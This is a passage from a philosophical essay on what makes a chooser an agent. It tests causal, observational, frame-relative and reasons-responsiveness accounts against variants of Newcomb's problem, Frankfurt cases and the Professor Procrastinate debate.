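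1. List the variables. Here they are the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Give each variable a "mechanism variable" that describes how it depends on the others. For where the mouse ends up, this is the chance of slipping. For the cheese, it is the chance that the cheese is on the right. For the direction, it is the mouse's decision rule.
3. Change one mechanism, keep the other outside mechanisms fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change. For example, put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and repeat the trial until the mouse has settled into a habit.
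4. If the mouse's decision rule changes, draw an arrow from the mechanism you changed to the decision rule. The mouse now has a 70% chance of getting the cheese by going left, so it should start going left.
5. Check that the mouse is responding because of what its choice achieves. Arrange for it to end up in a random square whichever way it goes, and then move the cheese again. An agent would have no reason to respond now.

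A similar check shows what the mouse wants. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the wrong side, it would start aiming left to get to the right. But if its position made no difference to whether it got the cheese, it would stop caring about the ice. So it cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose what is best for them and don't switch between equally good rules for no reason.

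Moving a wasp's cricket every time she goes inside is a change of mechanism in this sense, because leaving the cricket at the entrance no longer keeps it there. A single move doesn't count, because it gives her nothing to learn from. The procedure would also require the check in step 5, which none of the experiments in the table included, so even the wasps that changed their routine have not been through the full test.

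### Thermostats and their designers

Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat connected to it will still turn it on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. So the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the modification, they would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error, because the training process would produce a different program if actions had different effects, but the finished program usually wouldn't adapt.

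In the same way, CooperateBot fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with a programmer who chose it because of the payoffs. Only the programmer can take advice, so we need to treat the two separately here.

Omega's creatures are less like thermostats. Omega lets the coin decide which creature to build, and nothing in Treutlein's story suggests that it would have built a different one if the boxes had held different amounts. So adding Omega to a hard-coded creature produces an agent whose goal is to make the creature's act match the coin, rather than to increase the creature's winnings. If creatures who reached for one box tended to pick up both by accident, Omega would presumably build them differently to compensate.

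### Changing what is in the boxes

We can test the creature on its own by changing what it gets for taking the transparent box. This doesn't contradict Treutlein's story, because Omega guaranteed only what the creature would do in the original problem. Suppose we try two changes and make sure the creature knows about them. In one, the transparent box holds $2,000,000. In the other, the box is empty and taking it costs $1,000.

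| Chooser | Original payoffs | $2,000,000 in the transparent box | $1,000 charge for taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads agent with EDT installed | One-boxes | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| Tails agent with CDT installed | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
| Heads agent with a hard-coded rule | One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Tails agent with a hard-coded rule | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |

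The EDT agent takes both boxes when the transparent one holds $2,000,000 because that guarantees her at least $2,000,000, while the opaque box alone would give her at most $1,000,000. She doesn't need to know whether her act is still linked to the coin. The CDT agent leaves the transparent box behind when there is a charge because doing so makes her $1,000 better off, whatever the opaque box contains. Each agent with a hard-coded rule does the same thing in every column. The one that takes both boxes in the original problem is like the rock in the pipe. Its opaque box is empty, so taking both boxes gets it the most money it could get, but it would have taken both even if that had been a mistake.

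Each agent with an installed theory responds to only one of these changes, so we have to choose our changes carefully. If we had only raised the contents of the transparent box from $1,000 to $500,000, neither agent would have changed her choice, and we might have concluded that both had hard-coded rules. If a chooser responds to one change in its payoffs, it is not hard-coded for all of them, but a few failures to respond don't show that it is, because we may not have tried a change that matters to it. Brockmann's twelve persistent wasps might also have broken out of their routine on the twentieth attempt, as some of Baerends's wasps did.

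### A rule for one set of payoffs

Omega could also have written a rule that applies only to the original payoffs. The following program takes both boxes in the original problem and otherwise works out what EDT recommends:

```
if transparent == 1000 and opaque_if_full == 1000000:
    print("two-box")
else:
    print(edt_choice(transparent, opaque_if_full))
```

This program would take one box if there were a $1,000 charge for the other, and both if the transparent box held $2,000,000. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow into a chooser's decision rule if any two settings of a mechanism lead to different choices, so their procedure would seem to find a decision here. But in the original problem, the program's first two lines make it print "two-box" before it reaches the calculation involving the money, which would have led it to one-box.

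In this case we could detect the rule by trying payoffs close to the original ones. The program one-boxes if the transparent box holds $999 or $1,001, but two-boxes if it holds exactly $1,000. Nobody who wanted money would have a reason to treat $1,000 so differently. If the program used CDT in its last line, it would take both boxes at all three amounts, with or without the rule, and no change in the payoffs would reveal the rule. But such a rule would also be fairly harmless, like remembering the answer to a sum instead of doing the sum again.

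We could also change something the rule doesn't mention. Suppose a robber outside takes $5,000 from anyone carrying two boxes. An EDT or CDT agent who knew about the robber would take this into account, while the program would still print "two-box". But Omega could add "and there is no robber" to the first line. However many changes we tried, Omega could have written a rule that stops applying when any one of them is made.

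So a test based only on what the chooser does in other circumstances can miss a narrow enough rule. To detect the rule, we have to find the process inside the chooser that produced the act and ask what that process would have done if the payoffs had been different. With the rule still running, the program would have printed "two-box" whatever was in the boxes. (Some philosophers ask a similar question about the processes behind people's acts.) The advice test needs the same change, because Omega could write a rule that switches off whenever anyone offers advice.

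### When the choice affects only the predictor

The procedure can also miss agents, which matters for Newcomb's problem. Suppose Omega offers you a single opaque box, which you can pick up with your left hand or your right. Omega has put $1,000,000 in it if it predicted that you would use your left hand. Your choice of hand doesn't change what is in the box, so a follower of CDT has no reason to prefer either. Followers of EDT and of functional decision theory use the left. If Omega announced that it now rewards people who use their right hand, they would switch.

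Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram with this structure, in which two agents each make a choice that affects only the other's payoff. Here your choice of hand affects whether Omega's prediction is correct, and Omega's choice affects how much money you get. They point out that an agent's decision rule could still affect its own payoff by changing what the other agent does. But their assumptions rule out agents that try to benefit from this, so the procedure labels one of the two choices as a chance event. They regard this as a mistake and leave fixing it for future work.

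In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, taking the transparent box directly affects how much money the chooser gets, so the procedure can detect that effect. But the example shows that the definition isn't completely neutral between decision theories. The definition depends on whether a system would respond if its actions had different effects, but followers of EDT also respond to changes in what their actions are evidence of.

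### Agent models and device models

Changing a chooser's circumstances isn't always possible, and some researchers have tried to identify agents just by watching them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of explaining the same behaviour. A device model lists what the system does in response to each input. In an agent model, the system has a goal and usually does what best achieves it. An observer starts with a 50% probability that the system is an agent, then updates this with Bayes' rule according to how well each kind of model predicts its behaviour.

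They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent models, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons. In the device models, each move depended only on the triangle's previous move and on what was in front of it.

- When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the observer was almost certain that it was a device.
- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent.
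- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, the observer was still almost certain that it was an agent.
- When it followed the walls, the observer was almost certain that it was a device. Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but "turn right at a wall" explains its path well enough.

A thermostat is a borderline case for them, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". They see a stronger case for agency in a neural network that is part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network responds to each position without searching ahead. It can be described as a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, or much more simply as an agent that wants to win. Kenton and colleagues would probably disagree that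 it is an agent, because if the rules changed so that the losing player won, the network would keep playing in the old way until somebody retrained it.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. It considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a lucky rock for an agent. It also provides little evidence when the system has only a few possible actions. In the case of Omega's boxes, suppose the observer has two device models, "always one-box" and "always two-box", and two agent models, a follower of EDT and a follower of CDT, with the two models of each kind equally likely. If the chooser takes both boxes, half of the device models and half of the agent models predicted it, so the observer still thinks there is a 50% chance that the chooser is an agent.

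The observer would learn more from watching the chooser play again with a $1,000 charge. If the chooser now takes one box, neither constant program could have made both her choices. A device that takes both boxes unless there is a charge could have, so an observer who had included that device would have to decide how likely it was before she saw any choices. As the circumstances become more varied, a device model needs a longer list of responses, while "she wants money and follows CDT" stays the same length. So an observer may need to see a system in several circumstances before she can tell whether it is an agent or a device, even though Orseau and colleagues don't require it to respond to changed circumstances.

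### Choosing a frame

The observer's judgment of how likely each model is depends partly on what she already believes, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their measure is subjective. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference. They start from a definition that requires an agent to have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the definition doesn't settle.

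Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on how we describe it. We could draw its boundary in several places. We could say that its goal is to keep the room comfortable, but even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. A working thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if we treat it as following one fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same temperature.

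Kenton and colleagues also accept that their results depend on which variables we include. They describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. If we include the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the procedure classifies drawing the blueprint as a decision, but if we leave out the blueprint, it classifies the thermometer itself as the decision. The same applies to Treutlein's story. If we include Omega's construction of a hard-coded creature, building it is a decision and the creature's act is just an effect, but if we leave out the construction, the creature's act may look like a decision made to match the coin.

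Abel and colleagues show at most that we have to specify what we mean when we ask whether a coin-flip agent is an agent, and the purpose of the question can help us choose a frame. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. If we want to know whether a decision theory can guide the creature at the boxes, we should draw the boundary around the creature and leave Omega outside. We should also count a system as adapting if it chooses differently when the payoffs change. If following any fixed rule meant not adapting, no deterministic chooser would adapt, and we couldn't distinguish a follower of CDT from a program that always prints "two-box". Given these choices, the creature with CDT installed adapts and the one with a hard-coded rule doesn't.

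Some cases remain unclear even then, such as a hard-coded rule in an otherwise human brain. If we count the rule as part of the creature, the creature is the source of its act but doesn't adapt. If we don't, the rest of the brain adapts but isn't the source of the act, and the rule is more like Mentok, who took control of a one-boxer and forced him to take both boxes. Either way, the creature fails to meet one of the four conditions for this choice.

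### Making a policy instead of following one

A program could respond to changed payoffs without understanding anything about them, by looking up the best choice in a table that lists every combination of amounts up to $2,000,000. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton and colleagues' definition but add a requirement that might exclude such a program. They say a system has functional agency if it acts towards some objective, represents how its actions are related to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They treat functional agency as a matter of degree. In their examples, a thermostat represents no outcomes and doesn't adapt, a robotic gripper can adjust its grip after failures, and people can reconsider how they learn.

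An agent with CDT installed represents outcomes, since it has to work out what it would get by taking one box or two. But its method for working this out may be completely fixed. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes executing a policy from generating one, and requires an agent to generate its own. A program that monitors a group of computers and restores their settings when something goes wrong may run for years without human help, but its developers decided beforehand what it would do in each situation. Foster doesn't count this program, or a robot that moves along a preset path, as an agent. For him, an agent works out what to do while it is running, using its goals, observations and memory, without needing a complete model of the task in advance.

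He describes a range of systems, from fixed procedures through policies with adjustable settings and planners to ones that can devise an open-ended variety of plans. A coin-flip agent with a hard-coded rule comes first in this range. One that puts the payoffs into a formula and picks the larger result is further along, but it isn't clearly an agent. A creature that also thought of selling its winnings to an investor before opening the boxes would be a better candidate, at least if nobody had listed this among its options.

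Foster is trying to identify systems that need new methods of control and testing, and he calls his definition deliberately restrictive. It seems too restrictive for decision theory. Newcomb's problem supplies the options, so a chooser doesn't have to invent any to choose well or badly. Foster also admits that the large AI models behind the systems he has in mind are fixed functions when they run. So his distinction concerns how much of a system's behavior its designers worked out beforehand, not whether anything inside it is fixed. Omega, who predicts flawlessly, may have worked out everything its creature will do, but the creature could still make its own plans.

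### Responding to circumstances and responding to arguments

None of these accounts requires an agent to respond to arguments about how it should choose. The table compares them with the advice test, which has two versions because "advice" may or may not include plain information, such as news that there is a charge for the transparent box.

| Account | Must it respond to changed circumstances? | Must it respond to arguments? |
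|---|---|---|
| Advice test, if only arguments count | No | Yes |
| Advice test, if information also counts | Only if someone tells it about them | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Miehling and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Orseau and colleagues | No, but this may be evidence of agency | No |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Foster | Yes | No |

Kenton and colleagues say that people are easy to test because we can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. But telling them is only a convenient way to inform them. A mouse that learns where the cheese is by trial and error passes just as well.

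A chooser can therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other. A machine with CDT installed might have no input except a camera that reads the amounts on the boxes. You couldn't tell it about a charge or argue with it about EDT, but it would leave the transparent box if it saw a bill to pay inside, so it fails both versions of the advice test and passes the changed-payoff test. The three-line program that takes one box on reading "take one box" does the reverse. It obeys those words whatever the boxes contain, and without them it would take both boxes even if that cost $1,000.

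The machine with the camera seems much closer to being an agent than the program, which counts against making responsiveness to advice a requirement for agency. The machine compares its options by what they would bring, as decision theory says a chooser should, and we can ask whether it compares them correctly. But if CDT is the wrong theory, no argument will get the machine to follow a better one. Ms. Neutra's argument about the electrical outlets didn't persuade Professor Causey either, but unlike the machine, he could follow it and say why he rejected it.

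## People who respond to reasons only in part

Professor Causey understood the argument against touching the outlets and rejected it. Many people accept an argument and then ignore it. A smoker may agree with her doctor that she should stop, then light a cigarette on the way home. Hardly anyone would be an agent if agency required always acting on good reasons. Agency seems to require only some responsiveness to reasons, which a program that prints "two-box" whatever happens still lacks.

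### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza looked for a similar middle ground in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, though their subject was moral responsibility. In its chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, they compare three standards. Each concerns what would happen if the same kind of process led to a person's act but she had sufficient reason to act differently:

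- **Strong reasons-responsiveness:** she would recognise the reason and act on it.
- **Weak reasons-responsiveness:** there is at least one possible situation in which she would recognise such a reason and act on it.
- **Moderate reasons-responsiveness:** she would recognise such reasons in an understandable pattern of situations, and would act on one in at least one of those situations.

The strong standard is too demanding, since the smoker fails it but most people would still hold her responsible for smoking. The weak standard is too easy to meet. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets it because he would have refrained from stealing in some possible situation, but this doesn't seem enough to make him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. Suppose a man would see a $1,000 fine as a reason not to steal, but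 not a fine of $999 or $2,000. He responds to one reason, but so oddly that we would doubt he understood what a fine is.

The moderate standard requires a pattern of recognising reasons but only one example of acting on them. Cyr and Tognazzini explain why in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*. A person might see that breaking a promise counts against an act but be unable to see that causing pain does too. Fischer and Ravizza would excuse someone like this, so they require a pattern of recognition. But they think the ability to act on reasons is "all of a piece". If a process can turn one recognised reason into action, it can do the same with any other, so one example is enough.

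People can also respond to reasons to different degrees. For example, three people facing Omega's boxes might learn that there is a fee for taking the transparent one. One follows CDT, one craves the feeling of carrying two boxes, and one is a tails agent with a hard-coded rule.

| Fee | Follower of CDT | Person with the craving | Hard-coded tails agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Takes both | Takes both | Takes both |
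| $2,000 | Takes one | Takes both | Takes both |
| $100,000 | Takes one | Takes one | Takes both |

The person with the craving might think the feeling is worth $2,000, in which case she responds perfectly well to what she values. Or she might take the box even though she thinks the fee is a good reason to leave it. Her choices are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the table whether she has unusual tastes or trouble acting on her own judgment.

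### The addict and the man who would leave only for a fire

Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, describe a similar disagreement about addiction. One side holds that addicts have a brain disease that removes control over their actions, and the other sees addictive behaviour as a matter of normal choices. According to *The role of attentional biases in addictive decision-making*, people with an addiction sometimes take drugs out of habit, but far more often they decide to, knowing what they are doing. The article explains their reduced responsiveness to reasons by small but persistent biases in what they attend to. On this account, addiction works through a person's capacity to act intentionally rather than disabling it.

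Fischer and Ravizza's standard counts some severe addicts as responsible. They accept that someone like Brown, a drug user they discuss, can meet it even if he would resist the drug in only one situation, possibly quite an outlandish one. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the example of Fred, who is so afraid of leaving his house that he hasn't gone out for ten years. His family's arguments and incentives have all failed, and he has just missed his daughter's wedding. But Fred is even more afraid of fire, and if his house had been burning that day, he would have left and gone to the ceremony.

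Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, say that Fred is responsible for staying at home, though they are not inclined to blame him. His urge to stay is strong but not irresistible. They contrast him with an addict who has a truly irresistible urge and takes the drug because he knows that resisting is futile. They compare this addict to a sailor who knows that his rudder has broken and can no longer choose the direction of his boat. (If the addict was responsible for becoming addicted, he may also be responsible for what he does now, much as Ulysses was responsible for being at the mast.)

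It is less clear that Fred could have left for the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza think he could, because they believe anyone who can act on one reason can act on others. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues against this because psychopathy suggests there are at least two separate systems for acting on reasons. *Craving and Control* (2023) raises another difficulty. When we test someone's self-control by imagining a different situation, that situation must not change whatever gives her self-control. Panic about a fire might give Fred an ability to leave that he lacks on an ordinary day, so his leaving during a fire wouldn't show that he could have left for the wedding.

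We may not need to settle this to decide who counts as an agent. Fred stays at home because he finds going out too frightening, but a neighbour who shouted "Fire!" could get him out of the house, so he passes the middle version of the advice test. An irresistible urge to take a drug is more like a gene that compels, because someone with the urge would take the drug whatever anyone told him.

### What carries over from responsibility to agency

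Responsibility requires more than agency does. Fischer and Ravizza think that people must see themselves as responsible in order to be responsible. They therefore say that Phil, another of Mele's characters, isn't responsible either, because he has concluded after much thought that determinism is true and that nobody is responsible for anything. But if Omega offered Phil the boxes, he could still think about them and decide which to take, so this condition doesn't seem to apply to agency. Someone choosing how many boxes to take also doesn't need to recognise moral reasons.

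According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, philosophers usually understand agency as the capacity to act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for reasons. J. David Velleman objected that a person can disown the motives that move her, and that in that case, on the usual theory, she plays no part in her own act. Mele replied that she does take part, but defectively. For example, a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes still lights them herself.

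Fischer and Ravizza's focus on the process that produced the act seems useful for agency, as does their requirement that a person recognize reasons in an understandable pattern. The three-line program lacks such a pattern, since it responds to the words "take one box" but not to "the transparent box contains a bomb". Even a good pattern of responses may not be enough. According to the encyclopedia, beliefs respond to reasons too, but actions must also begin with intentions, which then guide them.

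### An intervener who does nothing

Some people respond to reasons but would do the same thing even if their reasons changed. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt used a case of this kind that he thought disproved the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise (Timpe 2020, *Causal History Matters, but Not for Individuation*).

In a version with Omega's boxes, Carla follows CDT. A neurosurgeon called Black wants her to take both boxes and has secretly put a device in her brain that will make her do so if she starts to favour taking only one. She never does. She works out that two-boxing is $1,000 better and takes both boxes, and the device only monitors her.

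| What Carla hears | What her reasoning favours | What the device does | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Both boxes | Only monitors her | Both boxes |
| A lie about a $2,000 fee | One box | Makes her take both | Both boxes |

Nothing anyone says can change which boxes Carla takes, so she fails the advice test if we consider only her output. We also couldn't test her response to reasons by changing the payoffs, since the device would hide it. Yet she seems to have chosen both boxes in the first row just as she would have if Black had never existed.

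Fischer and Ravizza deal with such cases by distinguishing a person from the process, or "mechanism", that leads to her act. Carla couldn't have taken only one box, but her act came from ordinary reasoning, and the lie would have led that reasoning to favour one box. To test the reasoning, we hold it fixed, leave out the device and change what she hears. The second row doesn't count against her, because a different process produces the act there.

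### A coin-flip agent who agrees with her rule

The CDT teacher's tails pupil resembles Carla. She wants both boxes and takes both, and Omega would have made sure that she took them even if she had wanted only one. Whether she chose them depends on how Omega made sure. It could have used a backup, which steps in only if she reaches the wrong conclusion:

```
act = deliberate(message)
if act == "one-box":
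    act = "two-box"
print(act)
```

Or it could have given her a rule that ignores her conclusion:

```
act = deliberate(message)
print("two-box")
```

Suppose both programs deliberate and conclude that they should two-box. The program with the backup prints its own conclusion, while the other discards its conclusion and prints "two-box" because of its rule. By Fischer and Ravizza's method, a pupil with a backup chose both boxes, while a pupil with the other kind of rule merely agreed with what the rule made her do. Strictly, only the program that discards its conclusion fits the hard-coded reading. If all six orphans had backups, three would have chosen their boxes, because one in each pair did what she intended.

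The decision also has to cause the act in the right way. The encyclopedia's entry on agency retells Donald Davidson's story of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber intends to get rid of the weight by loosening his grip, and this intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His intention caused the movement he had in mind, but he didn't perform an action. Similarly, if the pupil's decision to take both boxes made her so nervous that she knocked them into her bag, she wouldn't have taken them by choice.

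### Objections to picking out the process

One of the two programs chooses and the other doesn't, even though they print the same thing for every message. They would behave differently if someone repaired them. Deleting the two lines of the backup leaves a program that acts on its conclusions, while deleting the rule from the other leaves a program that prints nothing.

It is harder to say what belongs to the process. The backup checked the pupil's conclusion before letting it through, and Black's device had to monitor Carla. If we count the check as part of the process, the process always gives the same result, and the pupil no longer seems to have chosen. We can reply that the check changed nothing on this occasion. That reply works for a rule that is separate from the agent's reasoning, but not for Ben, to whom every argument for one-boxing seems flawed. Omega arranged his act by shaping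 his reasoning, so there is no separate device to exclude from the process.

Christopher Franklin objects that if the process behind a person's act could have led to something else, she could have done something else, contrary to what Frankfurt's case was meant to show. Cyr and Tognazzini reply that an act can be possible for someone who lacks the ability to do it, as when a poor golfer might hit a hole in one. Moya (2017), in *Free Will and Open Alternatives*, argues that freedom depends partly on the ability to do otherwise. If he is right, Carla may have been less free than she thought, but it doesn't follow that she failed to choose.

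*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* discusses a more basic objection from Carolina Sartorio. If what matters is how the act actually came about, it is unclear why we should care what would have happened in other situations. Cyr and Tognazzini answer that facts about other situations follow from a process being responsive, but don't make it responsive. Similarly, the chemicals in a match's head explain why it would light if someone struck it.

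Another objection concerns stories in which the outcome couldn't have been different. Yishai Cohen imagines a world in which people can kill by willing someone's death, and the victim can survive by willing the attempt to fail. Zoe travels back twenty years and tries to kill her younger self, who wills the attempt to fail. Young Zoe couldn't have let her older self kill her, because then the older Zoe would never have existed to make the attempt. So young Zoe seems not to have been responsive to reasons. If the attacker had been Amy, an unrelated time traveller, young Zoe would have counted as responsive, although nothing inside her would have been different.

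Cyr and Tognazzini reply that we should test young Zoe's decision-making in other circumstances. The same kind of process might lead her to let an enemy soldier kill her if this would save her community. We can treat Omega's guarantee the same way. A tails agent with CDT installed never takes just one box in Treutlein's story, but her reasoning would lead her to leave the transparent box if there were a large enough fee for taking it.

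### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes nothing prevents a person from doing what she should, but we know that she won't. Holly Smith devised the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version of it in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student who is about to give a job talk asks Professor Procrastinate to review the paper. If the professor agrees, she could write the review, but she will freely choose not to. The values in the table are invented.

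| What Procrastinate does | What the student gets | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the review | A first-rate job offer | 10 |
| Declines | Mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer | 6 |
| Agrees and doesn't write it | No offer | 0 |

Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. Actualists say she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. They disagree about whether her future failure should count when she decides what to do now, though they may share the same view of what she can do.

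Each view has awkward consequences. Possibilists have to say that she ought to agree even if agreeing would lead to disaster. Actualists let her escape a duty just by being the kind of person who wouldn't carry it out. In the encyclopedia's extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could refrain from killing anyone on either day, but actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today.

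Jackson and Pargetter are actualists who accept part of what possibilists say. They think the combination of acts Procrastinate should perform is agreeing and writing the review, but that if the choice is only between agreeing and declining, she should decline. They therefore reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

### Advice for someone who won't follow it

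Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend what to do. If he tells her to agree and write the review, she will follow only the first half of his advice, and the student will get no offer. He would do better to tell her to decline. Actualists think this advice is useful and true. Possibilists can give the same advice, but they have to say it is false, since she ought to agree. Fred Feldman defends this with the example of a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, although that is what he ought to do.

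A possibilist who doesn't want to mislead her can give conditional advice, such as "If you aren't going to write the review, decline." This is true on both views. Even if she would ignore this advice too, an actualist would still say that she ought to decline, and a possibilist that she ought to agree. So we can't infer that someone has no right choice just because advice would be useless to them.

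The friend may not be sure what she will do. If she would write the review with probability p after agreeing, agreeing is worth 10p and declining is worth 6, so he should advise her to agree only if p is above 0.6. This treats her later conduct as something to predict, like the weather, when choosing now. It fits the condition that decision theory applies only to options a person can adopt immediately. *Probabilism* offers an answer for people who think freedom requires an open future.

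When we ask what someone ought to do at a given moment, it would be a mistake to take for granted what she is freely doing at that moment. Smith argues for this with the example of Jones, who is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Jones would do best to stay in lane and not accelerate, but is about to change lanes without accelerating. If we take the lane change for granted, it would be better to accelerate, because this would disrupt traffic less. If we take the lack of acceleration for granted, it would be better to stay in lane. A driver who followed both pieces of advice would stay in lane, accelerate and hit the truck.

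Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, similarly object that actualists distinguish between some facts about what a person would do and others, although she has the same control over both. This matters for a tails agent with CDT installed. We know that she will take both boxes, but that is no reason to leave one-boxing off her list of options, because she is making that choice now.

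### "Will not" and "cannot"

Procrastinate's case depends on the difference between being unable to do something and being unwilling to do it. Smith suggested that a person is able to do something later if she would do it, supposing she wanted to now. Procrastinate may sincerely want today to write the review and still put it off next week, so on this test she is unable today to ensure that she writes it. When next week comes, she would write it if she wanted to, so she is then merely unwilling.

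With Omega's boxes, wanting and acting happen at nearly the same time. A tails agent with a hard-coded rule cannot one-box, because the rule would override a decision to do so. An agent with CDT installed would one-box if she decided to, so she can one-box but will not. Omega's guarantee does not make her unable to. We are likewise certain that Procrastinate won't write the review, because this is stipulated in the story, but both actualists and possibilists accept that she could.

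Some philosophers doubt that this test is enough, because people can't directly control what they want. Fred might leave the house if he wanted to, but be too frightened to want to. Douglas Portmore therefore adds two conditions. The person must be able to form the necessary intention, and it must be true that she would form it if she knew the relevant facts and responded to them as she should. The agent with CDT installed can intend to take one box, since she would form that intention if there were a large enough fee. Whether she meets the second condition depends on which decision theory is right. If EDT is right, she has sufficient reason to take one box and would take it if she responded as she should. Ben would then have a blind spot, because he can't see the force of any argument for taking one box. If CDT is right, neither of them has sufficient reason to take one box.

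The pupil with a backup is hard to classify. She cannot take only one box, but she takes both because she decided to. If a friend persuaded her to take only one, the backup would make her take both, and taking both would no longer be her choice.
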